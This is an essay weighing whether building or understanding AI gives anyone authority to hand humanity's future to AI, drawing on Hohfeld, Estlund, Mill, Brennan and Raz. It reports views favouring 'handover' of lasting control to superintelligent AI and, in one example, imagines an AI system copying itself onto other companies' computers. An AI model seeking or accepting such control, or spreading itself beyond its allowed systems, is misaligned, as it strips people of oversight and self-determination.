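# Whether building AI or understanding it best gives anyone authority over humanity's succession

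## What is claimed, and what it means to have authority

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), succession means that AI systems take humanity's place as the beings who direct the future, whether or not humans survive. Some people who work on AI expect this, some want it, and many fear it. The companies, executives and researchers who develop the most capable systems (the builders) could bring it about by their own work, and they understand the systems better than almost anyone else. Does building AI, or understanding it best, give anyone authority to decide whether succession happens? This question is separate from whether succession would be good. Political philosophers, legal theorists and theorists of expertise worked out most of the relevant ideas long before AI became a concern.

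The question became public late in 2026, in a dispute over handover, the form of succession in which living humans deliberately give AI lasting control over their future. Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, defended handover. In the version he seems to prefer, people who had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned (roughly, that it had the goals it should have) would ask it to arrange things "as you see fit". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted that line on 11 November and reported similar views among AI builders in San Francisco. One told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

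On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they argue that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. Amanda Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared handing over control to accepting autocracy, saying that quicker decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

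The employees reason about how well things would go under AI control, whereas Amodei's reply is about who may put people under it. A person could think handover would be splendid and still hold that only humanity as a whole could choose it, or think it would be a disaster and still accept that a fair worldwide vote would bind her. Teslo has both worries, since the promised future looks to her close to a dystopia and she cannot see what part the consent of most of humanity plays in it.

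### Succession and handover

Handover is narrower than succession because it requires a deliberate and lasting transfer of control. Succession could also happen gradually, as institutions pass one function after another to machines until nobody can take them back. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks much of the industry has quietly accepted something like this. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball says he despises this view, and that he thinks people share it because they believe the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

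Succession might also leave no humans. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Émile Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humanity. In the wider debate, "successionism" often means only welcoming human extinction, but succession as defined above also includes versions in which humans live on in comfort.

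Leaving a decision to a machine is not by itself handover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), points out that his coding assistant already makes decisions for him. Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports his denial alongside his February remark that, for decisions on which lives or safety depend, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The two statements are consistent so long as people can take the task back. If they can't, the difference between completing a task and governing becomes less clear. A country that had trained no human doctors for thirty years would in practice have handed over medicine, regardless of its laws, and enough such cases might amount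 to a succession that nobody chose.

### Six things "getting to decide" can mean

People who say that builders get to decide about succession could mean at least six things, and these have very different consequences for everyone else.

Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a subject because one knows it better than others do. A weather forecaster has this kind of authority about tomorrow's weather. If she expects rain at three, her neighbours have good reason to believe her, but she has no right to cancel their outdoor wedding. Whether they should go ahead depends partly on how much they mind getting wet, and she has no special knowledge of that.

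Practical authority is the standing to decide what others must do or accept. When a football referee awards a penalty, for example, the players have to accept it, even those who had a better view of the tackle. The decision binds them because he made it, and within limits it still binds them when he is wrong.

A liberty is only the absence of a duty not to do something. A woman who opens a café opposite an older one is at liberty to do so, even if she takes half its customers. Her liberty puts the older café's owner under no duty to accept the loss, and he is equally at liberty to cut his prices to win them back.

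Ownership combines several kinds of rights over a thing. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, insist that others leave it alone, and lend or sell it. But owning the bicycle does not give her the right to ride it through a neighbour's vegetable bed.

Then there is the veto, which is standing to stop something without standing to carry it through. If a couple own a house together and a sale needs both signatures, either can block the sale and neither can make it alone. The distinction matters here because the standing to refuse succession might be spread far more widely than the standing to bring it about. (A builder who declines to build a dangerous system is not exercising a veto, since a competitor may go ahead. She is only leaving a liberty unused.)

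Bare power, the last of these, is the ability to bring something about, with or without any standing to do it. A driver who parks across a gateway can keep a household in all afternoon but has no standing to do so. Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) separates "power to", which is close to plain ability, from "power over", a relation in which one party can get another to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The first party may do this by changing the other's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. AI builders have a great deal of "power to" and growing "power over".

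Whether they may use it is a question of legitimacy, which concerns whether exercising power over others is morally permissible, not merely whether someone has that power. Legitimacy can exist without practical authority. A passer-by who drags a stranger out of the path of a bus legitimately exercises power over him, but gains no standing to tell him where to walk next. So even a builder who could justify one intervention in other people's lives would not have shown that they had a duty to obey her.

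### Liberties, claims and powers

A similar confusion arose in law, where judges used the single word "right" for several different relations. Wesley Hohfeld (1913) distinguished them in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. He thought these relations were too basic to define formally, so he identified each by its opposite and its correlative, meaning the position that another party must occupy whenever someone holds it. The table gives the correlatives, using the now usual terms "claim" for his strict sense of "right" and "liberty" for his "privilege".

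| Position | What its holder has | What the other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes her an act or a restraint | A duty | A lender can demand her money back |
| Liberty | She has no duty to refrain | No claim that she refrain | A guest may leave a party early |
| Power | She can change someone's claims, duties or liberties | A liability: their position is open to change | A manager can put a clerk on the early shift |
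| Immunity | Someone cannot change her position | A disability: they lack the power | A neighbour cannot sell her car |

Leif Wenar's entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these positions to chemical elements, and familiar rights to the molecules they form. Ownership of the bicycle combines a liberty to ride it, a claim that others keep off it, a power to sell it, and an immunity against anyone else's selling it. A veto is an immunity that its holder can waive. Practical authority is a power, in this sense, to place other people under duties.

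Two of the six kinds of standing do not appear in the table. Epistemic authority is missing because knowing more than someone does not change her claims or duties. Bare power is missing for the same reason. The driver blocking the gateway has changed what the household can do, but not what he owes them. Hohfeld was writing about courts, but philosophers also apply his scheme to moral rights, which are the ones at issue here. A company might wrong people by building something the law permits.

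### What deciding succession would take

If builders have only a liberty to hand humanity's future to an AI, they do no wrong by trying. But everyone else keeps the liberties and powers they had before, including those to ignore the AI's instructions, to legislate against it and to have it shut down. The handover would last only until somebody used them. To make it binding, the builders would have to put others under a duty to accept it, or take away the powers by which others could reverse it, such as voting out a government or amending a constitution. Without those people's agreement, only someone with practical authority over them could do either without wronging them, and a handover that lasted without agreement or authority would rest on power alone.

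People can give away only what is theirs. A tenant, for example, can't sell the flat. An engineer who wants an AI to run her own life can perhaps let it, but she has only one of some eight billion shares in decisions about humanity's future, and she has no power to sign over the rest.

This authority would also be unusually large. Lazar measures power over others by its degree (how much one party can do to another), its scope (how much of the other's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). The chief executive of an ordinary company may have considerable power over a few thousand people during working hours. Whoever settled a handover would make a single decision with power near the top of all three measures.

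The authority needed to decide succession might have to cover future people too. Each generation can ordinarily reverse earlier decisions, as a parliament can repeal its predecessors' laws. Lasting AI control would take that power from people not yet born, who can neither agree nor object. Philosophers dispute whether people who don't exist yet can hold claims against anyone now, so the safe conclusion is that deciding succession needs authority over everyone living and perhaps over their descendants. If succession meant extinction, there would be no later humans to bind, and only authority over the living would be at issue.

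A builder may answer that nobody needs authority over humanity's succession because nobody will ever decide on it. Car makers put carriage drivers out of work by selling cars, without ever deciding to do so. This is a fair reply where succession comes by drift, but builders would then have to justify a liberty to build regardless of the consequences, instead of a decision that binds everyone. The reply doesn't apply to handover, which somebody has to choose.

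It also matters whose authority an argument is meant to support. The Anthropic employees in Mills's report argue for the authority of a sufficiently capable AI. Even if such an AI would govern legitimately once in place, somebody would still have to judge that it is good enough and install it. Alexander's condition, as Teslo quotes it, is that we "determine to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but the AI's goodness does not settle who "we" are.

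### How openly anyone claims it

Few builders assert such authority outright. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman had once said that if he weren't in on this, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Torres uses the quote as an epigraph.

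Commentators disagree about how far to believe Amodei's disavowal. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. But they disagree about what Amodei wants. Even if he is sincere, he could be acting in a way that makes sense only if he has authority he has never claimed.

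Garrison Lovely (2026) presses that charge in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone. Lovely cites a September interview in which a CBS reporter asked whether Amodei would give the technology up to the government. Amodei said he would, to "the right combination of governments", then added that he didn't know about handing it over but favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance. Lovely concludes that Amodei appears to think he deserves a primary say because he is the best at building. This goes further than the interview, in which Amodei's reason was that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, which is a reason to distrust both.

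Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds a similar presumption in a plan that Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, the more safety-minded companies race to build very powerful AI with as long a lead as they can get, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that this amounts in practice to the openly domineering plans of people its supporters would disown, since both rest on the thought that "we are the good guys". A company that followed the plan would be deciding for everyone how much risk to run, how much safety work was enough, and when the rest of the world had to start living with the result, even though the plan is not one for handover.

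Still, a builder's conduct is weak evidence of what he believes. If he goes ahead alone, he may think he has authority, but he may also think that he needs none, that someone worse will do it if he doesn't, or, like the man Teslo spoke to, that it can no longer be stopped. Only the builder who thinks he has authority is claiming it, even implicitly. But the others leave everyone else in much the same position, and they also owe an explanation of why that is permissible.

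### Four arguments for the builders' standing

Because builders seldom state the case, the arguments below are reconstructions. An asterisk marks the premise on which each depends.

The argument from knowledge:

1. Builders know better than other people whether and how AI should take humanity's place.
2. \* Whoever knows best how a decision should go has practical authority to make it.
3. So builders have practical authority over succession.

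Premise 1 is far from obvious. Teslo, who takes builders' forecasts seriously, remarks that people close to a technology don't reliably foresee its effects on society. A claim about what should happen also needs more than a forecast to support it. Even if we accept Premise 1, it establishes only epistemic authority. The argument relies entirely on Premise 2 to turn that into a power over other people.

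The argument from service:

1. A body has practical authority over people if they would act better, by reasons they already have, by following its decisions than by judging for themselves, provided the matter is one where acting rightly counts for more than deciding for oneself.
2. People would act better, by reasons they already have, if they followed the builders' decision about succession.
3. \* Succession is a matter where acting rightly counts for more than deciding for oneself.
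4. So builders have practical authority over succession.

This argument is more careful, since it ties authority to the reasons of the people subject to it. It also explains the appeal of the self-driving car, an example that Mills says supporters of handing over decisions like to cite. Most passengers care more about arriving alive than about steering. Premise 3 assumes that humanity relates to its own future as a passenger relates to a car journey. Amodei seems to doubt the general principle. According to Mills, he expects that people will often want "to stay in charge", even at the cost of deciding less well.

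The argument from making:

1. Builders made the AI systems that could take humanity's place.
2. Whoever makes a thing owns it.
3. \* Whoever owns a thing has practical authority over what it does to other people.
4. So builders have practical authority over succession.

The bicycle and the vegetable bed already count against premise 3. Lovely gives a bigger example. He asks readers to imagine that an entrepreneur had built the first nuclear weapons and conceded only that governments might have some part in deciding how to use them. Few people would think that owning the bombs settled who should make those decisions. A defender of the argument has to explain why AI is different, or find a version of the maker's right that does not depend on ownership.

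The argument from needing no permission:

1. People are at liberty to do whatever nobody has a claim that they not do.
2. Nobody has a claim that builders not build AI that could take humanity's place.
3. So builders are at liberty to build it.
4. \* Whoever is at liberty to build it has practical authority to settle, for everyone, whether it takes humanity's place.
5. So builders have practical authority over succession.

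A sensible defender would probably stop at line 3. The dispute would then be about premise 2 and whether people have a claim against having such a risk imposed on them. But a defender who stops there gives up a good deal, because a liberty to build does not oblige anyone to accept what follows, and it leaves governments and everyone else free to stop the builders by any means they are at liberty to use.

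## Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

The argument from knowledge assumes that whoever knows best how a decision should go has practical authority to make it. People have made this claim about governments since ancient Athens. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) calls rule by those who know more "epistocracy" and divides the case for it into three tenets, each of which has a counterpart for succession.

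| Tenet | For politics | For succession |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how people made them | There are better and worse answers to whether AI should take humanity's place, whatever anyone decides |
| Knowledge | A relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do | Builders know those answers better than others do |
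| Authority | Their better knowledge warrants their having political authority over others | Their better knowledge warrants their settling the matter for everyone |

Estlund accepts the truth tenet, and most people who have a view about succession should too. He means truth in a minimal sense, in which "handover would be unjust" is true if and only if handover would be unjust. Some democrats would rather deny that political questions have right answers, because then nobody could claim to know them. But then they can't object that the builders chose badly, only that the builders used the wrong procedure to choose.

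Estlund accepts the knowledge tenet too. It doesn't require anyone to be infallible or born wiser, and it is compatible with owing everyone equal respect. Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, finds a more radical strategy in Jürgen Habermas, who on this reading undermines the idea that some people could have superior knowledge of this kind. If that worked, the argument would fail at this step. Estlund's approach is safer, since it still works if some people do know best. He also concedes less than AI builders need to claim authority, because he grants only that such people exist, and someone could agree with him while thinking them as likely to be judges or nurses as engineers.

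### The pilot and the extra votes

In *The Republic*, Plato compares the state to a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than his crew, but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none has learned to steer and they insist that steering can't be taught. They drug the captain, take over the ship and feast on its stores. A true pilot studies the seasons, sky, stars and winds, but the sailors dismiss him as a star-gazer.

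An AI builder could easily read Plato's story of the ship with politicians as the captain, the public as the crew, and engineers as the only people aboard who understand the weather. The story makes the sailors look foolish for ignoring the pilot, but Plato's two remarks on whether he may take the helm from them don't fit together well. Plato writes that the true pilot must steer whether or not other people like it. But he also thinks that a pilot shouldn't have to beg sailors to obey him, since it is for the sick to go to the doctor, which they do by choice.

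John Stuart Mill made a milder proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Nearly everyone would have a vote, but better-educated people would have two or more. He argued that when people with a shared interest disagree, someone has to give way, and it should be whoever has the worse judgement. He thought nobody could tell which of two individuals was wiser, though they could make a fair guess about large groups. So he would have given extra votes to graduates, members of the professions, and people who had done certain kinds of skilled or managerial work for about three years. A poor man could earn them by passing an examination. Wealth alone would not count, except as a stopgap. Many interpreters think Mill wanted this only while Britain moved towards universal suffrage, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes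 that reading. Mill did write that he would favour plural voting even if his best hopes for equal suffrage were certain to come true.

Estlund considers Mill's proposal the most formidable version of epistocracy, partly because it avoids Aristotle's objection to rule by a wise few. Aristotle argued that a larger group may decide better than its wisest members would alone, even though its average member is less wise. Similarly, the top several students working together would beat the best one on an exam. Mill keeps the large group but gives some members more weight.

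But Mill's scheme would not let builders settle succession, because he insisted that the privileged voters must never outweigh the rest of the community. He thought the best position for any class was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Ten thousand builders with ten votes each would have a hundred thousand votes in a world of eight billion people. Mill also required that people in general be able to understand and accept the grounds for extra votes.

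### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund's reply to anyone who claims authority because of what they know is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. Even if there are true standards for judging political decisions (the truth tenet) and some people know them better than others (the knowledge tenet), it doesn't follow that those people may give orders.

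The most obvious premise an epistocrat could add to fill the gap is that whoever actually knows best what should be done may make and enforce the laws. Estlund objected to this premise in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. If it were true, people could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholics were correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only Catholics would have to decide. He thought the argument was no better with economists in place of Catholics.

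Building AI does not strengthen anyone's claim to rule. A company powerful enough to hand over humanity's future would have to convince only itself that it knew best.

An epistocrat could answer that people can misapply a true principle. A builder who wrongly thought he knew best would simply lack the authority he claimed, and his mistake would be no more an objection to the principle than a false confession is an objection to punishing the guilty. This is a fair reply. Someone who states the extra premise openly is not committing a fallacy, and Estlund then has to explain why the premise is false. (Nor is it the only premise available, since Joseph Raz, for example, ties authority to how well it serves those who obey.)

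### Who must be able to accept it

Estlund's explanation is that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. By "qualified" he means something like "reasonable", though he deliberately leaves most of the definition open. He defends this qualified acceptability requirement by comparing it with two simpler alternatives.

Estlund thinks people can be mistaken and still be entitled to a justification they could accept, as long as the mistake isn't too crazy or vicious. He rejects counting every objection, because a man who believed that his race had a right to rule others could then defeat the case for giving everyone the vote simply by disagreeing with it. He also rejects counting only objections that rest on the truth, because if the pope really did have direct knowledge of God's will, atheists would have no complaint about being forced to live by Catholic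 doctrine.

If someone's power is justified by her knowing best, people must be able to accept that she knows best. Estlund doubts that any such claim about particular citizens would pass this test, and the AI builders' claim looks no better. Even if they are right about succession and are the best judges of it, a sane and decent person could doubt this, if only because builders disagree with one another. Ball, for example, disagrees with the Anthropic employees who favour handover. Somebody would have to say which builders are the experts, and reasonable people could doubt that as well.

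Reasonable people also doubt that majorities are wise, so Estlund has to explain why the requirement doesn't rule out democracy. He answers that a majority rules over a minority only on the decision at hand, whereas unequal voting puts some people formally and permanently under others. That additional subjection needs additional justification, and without it nobody has the power in question. This answer may not cover a worldwide vote to give AI lasting control, because the losers couldn't hope to win the next vote, as they can in an ordinary election. A majority that chose succession might therefore need a better justification than majorities usually do.

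### Caplan's reply

The 2006 debate began with an essay by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. He argued that voters are irrational as well as ignorant, because holding silly political beliefs does them almost no personal harm. He wanted to rely less on democracy and more on markets and private choice. Estlund answered that political questions are moral as well as factual, so his morally wise mother might do better overall than the economists. He added that this wouldn't entitle her to rule anybody.

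Caplan then pointed out that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*. He accepted that there could be legitimate bosses but denied that "because I know best" was enough to make somebody one. Caplan thought that reason still sounded more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He added, in Cato Unbound, that Estlund's requirement (then called general acceptability) seemed very close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan considered the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious". He asked how wrong a majority could be before it was too unreasonable to be boss, unless "reasonable" just meant popular.

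The charge of circularity is too strong, because the requirement does not mention voting and a popular view can fail it. Caplan's question is harder to answer. Estlund gives a few clear examples of disqualified views, such as those of Nazis, but otherwise draws the line between qualified and disqualified views as his argument requires. It is therefore hard to tell how much his conclusion depends on the principle and how much on where he draws the line.

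Still, a builder would gain little by borrowing Caplan's tactic. A single qualified objection defeats a justification, even if nobody holds it. The builder would therefore need to show that every possible doubt about his judgement was unreasonable, including the doubts of other AI researchers. He might be right that most people get their ideas about AI from films, but that would show only that many people object for bad reasons.

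### Experts the requirement lets through

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that Estlund's requirement doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. He imagines a country where everyone is a Nazi except an enlightened few. Estlund gives no weight to Nazi objections, so he cannot use them to reject the claim that the few may rule because they know better. Estlund could accept rule by the few, but then he would be an epistocrat of a sort, and would have to explain why other epistocrats are wrong to set a higher standard for whose objections count.

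Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks an objection shouldn't count against one arrangement if it applies equally to all the others. Estlund's worry that an educated elite may share hidden biases is an example, since the whole electorate may have hidden biases too. Epistocracy can also take milder forms than rule by a small elite. For example, judges might have extra votes on criminal justice, and teachers on schools. Most people already accept something similar for children, whom adults govern partly because adults know better.

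A builder might cite these examples to ask for extra votes on AI. That might be sensible for some questions, such as how to test a new model. But the example of judges and teachers is appealing because the privileges balance out. A teacher with two votes on schools has one vote on prisons, and nearly everybody could belong to a favoured group on some subject. A decision about succession would cover schools, prisons and everything else at once. Whoever had extra weight in it would have extra weight on every subject, leaving none on which the others could be favoured.

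Lippert-Rasmussen rejects Estlund's argument, but he also denies that greater expertise always warrants authority, because the options open to a group depend on who is choosing. People may resist orders from experts but accept losing a vote, and they may work harder at a plan they helped make. So the experts' best available option can be worse than an ordinary electorate's second best, even if everyone agrees on who the experts are.

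The argument is hard to apply to succession because it assumes that rulers need people's cooperation. If AI systems could run an economy and an army without human help, public resistance might make little difference to the results. The argument would then be weakest when the public was least able to resist. Estlund's requirement would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how much trouble the unconvinced can cause.

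### Brennan's different route

The group blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians observed in 2016 that epistocrats "strike many people as authoritarian". Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, defends a less authoritarian-sounding version of epistocracy. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he accepts that knowing best doesn't give anyone authority, but argues that incompetence takes it away. His model is a jury. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, or because they dislike his face, they wrong him, and nobody should enforce their verdict. Brennan's competence principle extends this to politics. He thinks it is presumptively unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith.

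The principle is a reason to reject an incompetent decision-maker, but it doesn't establish who should replace them. A man convicted by a drunken jury has a right to a better jury, but that doesn't make the bystander who knows most about criminal law his judge. To justify epistocracy, Brennan must also argue that it would produce better results. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, lists some forms epistocracy could take: incompetent people might have no votes or fewer votes, or an expert body might veto incompetent decisions.

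Builders could invoke the principle in self-defence. Suppose voters banned AI research after a scare about an accident that never happened. The ban would take away the builders' liberty, and they could reasonably complain that nobody should lose their liberty because of a decision made so badly. But the complaint would entitle them only to a more competent decision about the ban, not to any power over the voters.

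Everyone else could use the principle against the builders. A handover would affect people's liberty and prospects more than almost any law, so the principle would require those who chose it to be competent to do so. They would need to know how to build an AI and also foresee how societies would develop under its control. Reiss cites Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political forecasting, in which 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions and were often only slightly more accurate than chance. They did especially badly when looking three to five years ahead. Brennan defends the experts on the grounds that Tetlock chose questions they considered hard. That doesn't help the builders, because the consequences of succession are also hard to predict.

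It could turn out that neither the public nor the builders are competent to decide. By Brennan's principle, nobody could then impose succession on anyone. This would not leave matters evenly balanced between the two sides, since the public needs less competence to withhold its agreement than the builders need to bring about a lasting transfer of power. A patient can turn down an operation without knowing any surgery. (A builder may say that delay also costs lives, if an AI in charge would have cured diseases sooner. But not providing a benefit is usually easier to justify than imposing a risk.)

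Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, thinks something close to Brennan's approach would pass Estlund's own test. Reasonable people will always disagree about who the experts are, he argues, but no reasonable person could deny that certain voters are clearly ignorant, so a system could exclude those voters. Even if Hall is right, this would help the builders very little, because anyone who understood roughly what was at stake would keep a vote, and the builders would still be a tiny minority of voters.

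### The doctor who knows best

Even in medicine, which might seem the best case for obeying experts, expertise doesn't give a doctor authority over her patients. Estlund remarks that it would be hard to think of anything stupider than holding a vote on a life-and-death treatment, but he points out that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. A surgeon may be certain, and correct, that a man will die without an operation. If he understands this and refuses, she can argue with him but she may not operate, even if he doesn't dispute her expertise.

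Mill would have agreed about the surgeon. Where something concerns only one person, he wrote, that person may follow his own opinion, however much wiser somebody else is. He wanted to give the wise extra weight only in matters that people share. Succession is certainly a shared matter, so an epistocrat can say, with some reason, that the surgeon is a poor comparison. A patient's refusal leaves other people free to have operations, whereas one person's refusal of succession would stop it for everyone. If all eight billion people had the patient's right to refuse, any of them could veto succession, and no government could get everyone's consent. The surgeon's case therefore doesn't give each person a veto over succession, but it does show that expertise alone can fail to confer authority even when lives are at stake and nobody doubts the expert.

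Doctors' authority to treat unconscious patients without consent does not extend to an AI builder deciding humanity's succession. A builder might draw the comparison because humanity has no agreed way of giving consent. But doctors do only what can't wait, respect any earlier refusal they know of, and let the patient make his own decisions again once he wakes up. Humanity can already discuss succession, if slowly and badly, and a handover that was meant to last would not give the decision back.

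### The air crash and the plea of emergency

Estlund describes a case in which an expert does seem to gain authority without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says. Joe refuses. On the traditional view that nobody has authority over a person without his consent, Joe has escaped any duty to obey her by behaving badly. Estlund finds this hard to believe. People already accept that consent sometimes has no effect, as when someone agrees to become a slave. He suggests that a refusal can also have no effect, if it was wrong to refuse. Joe would then be under the flight attendant's authority as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

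She keeps her authority even when she makes small mistakes. If she tells Joe to fetch bandages from an overhead compartment, and he correctly thinks it would be better to look for fresh water first, he should still fetch the bandages unless a great deal depends on it. He would not have to obey a sufficiently bad order. Hall denies that Joe is under her authority at all. In his view, people in an emergency have a duty to get the urgent task done, and they should follow a leader when that is an efficient way to do it, but they have no duty to accept the leader's authority. If Hall is right, an emergency cannot give a builder authority, so the builder's plea depends on Estlund's account being correct.

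Estlund's account is in some respects very favorable to the builder. If Joe would have been wrong to refuse, he is bound even if nobody asked for his agreement. A builder could therefore claim authority over people he had never consulted by saying that they ought to agree. His claim would depend on whether they really would be wrong to refuse.

The importance of a task is not enough to make it wrong to refuse to help. Estlund imagines that his religion is the true one and that a temple to his god would have great objective value. Other people would still have no duty to obey him if he told them to help build it. People do have a duty to help when a competent rescuer calls on them to save someone from drowning. A builder who promises a magnificent future under AI is making a request like Estlund's. It would be like the rescuer's only if he were trying to prevent a disaster.

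Even a real need for someone to take charge does not show who it should be. Estlund imagines a community called Prejuria that has no courts, where a shopkeeper, Prudence Powers, is widely believed to have burned down a rival's store. In one version, the church fathers decide the punishments. In another, a private group sets up juries of six citizens chosen at random. Estlund thinks people would be wrong to reject the juries, because no reasonable person could doubt that they would do better than no system. But someone could reasonably doubt this about the church fathers, who come from a very narrow group, so Powers would do nothing wrong by refusing their authority. AI builders who declared an emergency and took charge would look much more like the church fathers than the juries.

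The flight attendant's claim is much easier to accept. Anyone can see that the plane has crashed. The airline trained her for this, and the passengers knew when they boarded that the crew would be in charge in an emergency. A builder usually has to persuade people that there is an emergency, and he has appointed himself. He may also have helped to cause it. If the danger comes from rival companies racing to build something unsafe, a builder in the race is part of the danger and could reduce it by slowing down. This doesn't always disqualify him, since a crew whose carelessness caused the crash might still be the best people to organise the rescue. But people would have much less reason to obey a builder who could end the emergency by stopping his own work.

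The orders also differ. Joe has to fetch things and carry people for an hour or two. The flight attendant's authority over him ends when the rescuers arrive, and he can stop obeying sooner if her orders become disastrous. A handover would require people to give up the ability to reverse it. Joe's duty to tolerate small errors makes sense because he can still respond to large ones, which nobody could do after a handover that worked as intended.

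Estlund adds that normative consent creates a duty to obey but doesn't permit anyone to do anything to people who disobey. Suppose a friend has often lent you her car, and you refuse to lend her yours when you don't need it. You are wrong to refuse, but she still may not take the car. So even if everyone ought to accept an AI's rule, a builder who took away their power to vote it out would need some other justification. Estlund keeps the qualified acceptability requirement as a condition on the use of force.

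Some of the flight attendant's authority could carry over to an AI builder. Suppose engineers at an AI company discover that one of their systems is copying itself onto other companies' computers, and they tell those companies to disconnect certain machines at once. The engineers know more than anyone else about the situation, there is no time for a debate, and the instruction is limited and easy to reverse. A company that refused would probably be acting wrongly, and on Estlund's account it would be bound to comply even if the engineers had listed a few machines by mistake. The engineers would have real authority, partly because of their knowledge, but only to contain an AI for a few days.

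The argument is hardest for a critic to answer when only an AI can prevent the disaster. A builder might say that a hostile system will take over within a week unless people let a friendly one take control first. If the evidence were good enough, people might have a duty to cooperate until the danger was over. To justify a permanent handover, the builder would have to claim that the danger will never end and that humans can never safely regain control. That is a claim about who should govern from now on, like Plato's about the pilot, and reasonable people could doubt it even if they agreed about the emergency.

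## Authority as a service to those who obey

A builder who can't argue directly from "I know best" to "I should rule" might add a premise about the people he wants to rule. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought that one person could have authority over others because obeying that person helped them do what they already had reason to do. On this view, expertise matters only insofar as it helps them do that. This is probably the strongest argument from expertise to practical authority, and a builder could use it to claim that people should follow the experts into succession for reasons they already have.

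In *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 restatement of his theory of authority, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, finds two puzzles in this question: how a person with her own judgement could have a duty to set it aside, and how anyone can create a duty merely by expressing an intention to create it. Raz's solution, which he called the service conception, is that someone can impose duties on others at will if they have sufficient reason to be under such duties, and that the person's usefulness to them can supply that reason.

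### The theory in a yacht club

In Placani's example, a yacht club's board forbids inflatable water toys in the marina. A member who owns a large inflatable slide might want to know whether she has to obey.

On Raz's dependence thesis, the board should base its rules mainly on reasons that already apply to the members, such as their interest in undamaged boats and a clear channel. If it banned inflatables because the treasurer's cousin hires out canoes, it would be serving the cousin rather than the members. The board may sometimes serve the members' reasons indirectly, for instance by choosing a rule that is easy to administer, as long as those reasons remain its main concern.

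Raz's main test of whether she has to obey is the normal justification thesis. Under this test, the board has authority over her if she would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following its rules than by judging each case herself. She knows that the water looks calm this morning, but the board knows when the ferry is due, what the club's insurance covers and what happened last August.

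Conforming to a reason means doing what it requires, whatever one's motive. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates this with a man who visits his grandmother in hospital because he hopes to run into a woman he likes. He conforms to his reason to visit his grandmother, though he doesn't act for that reason. Similarly, the member who keeps her slide ashore only because of the rule conforms to her safety reasons without acting for them.

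The rule also replaces her own weighing of the reasons, which Raz calls pre-emption. If the board had only asked members to leave their slides at home, she could have weighed the request along with everything else. An order is meant to settle the matter. The board has already considered the reasons for and against slides, so she would count them twice if she weighed them again alongside the rule. Raz compares this to a court judgment, after which neither side can sue again over the original complaint. She may still think the rule is silly, and say so at the annual meeting, but she may not act on that opinion. The rule replaces only the reasons the board was supposed to weigh, so she can still throw the slide to a drowning man. Raz also accepts that a clearly mistaken order might not replace any reasons.

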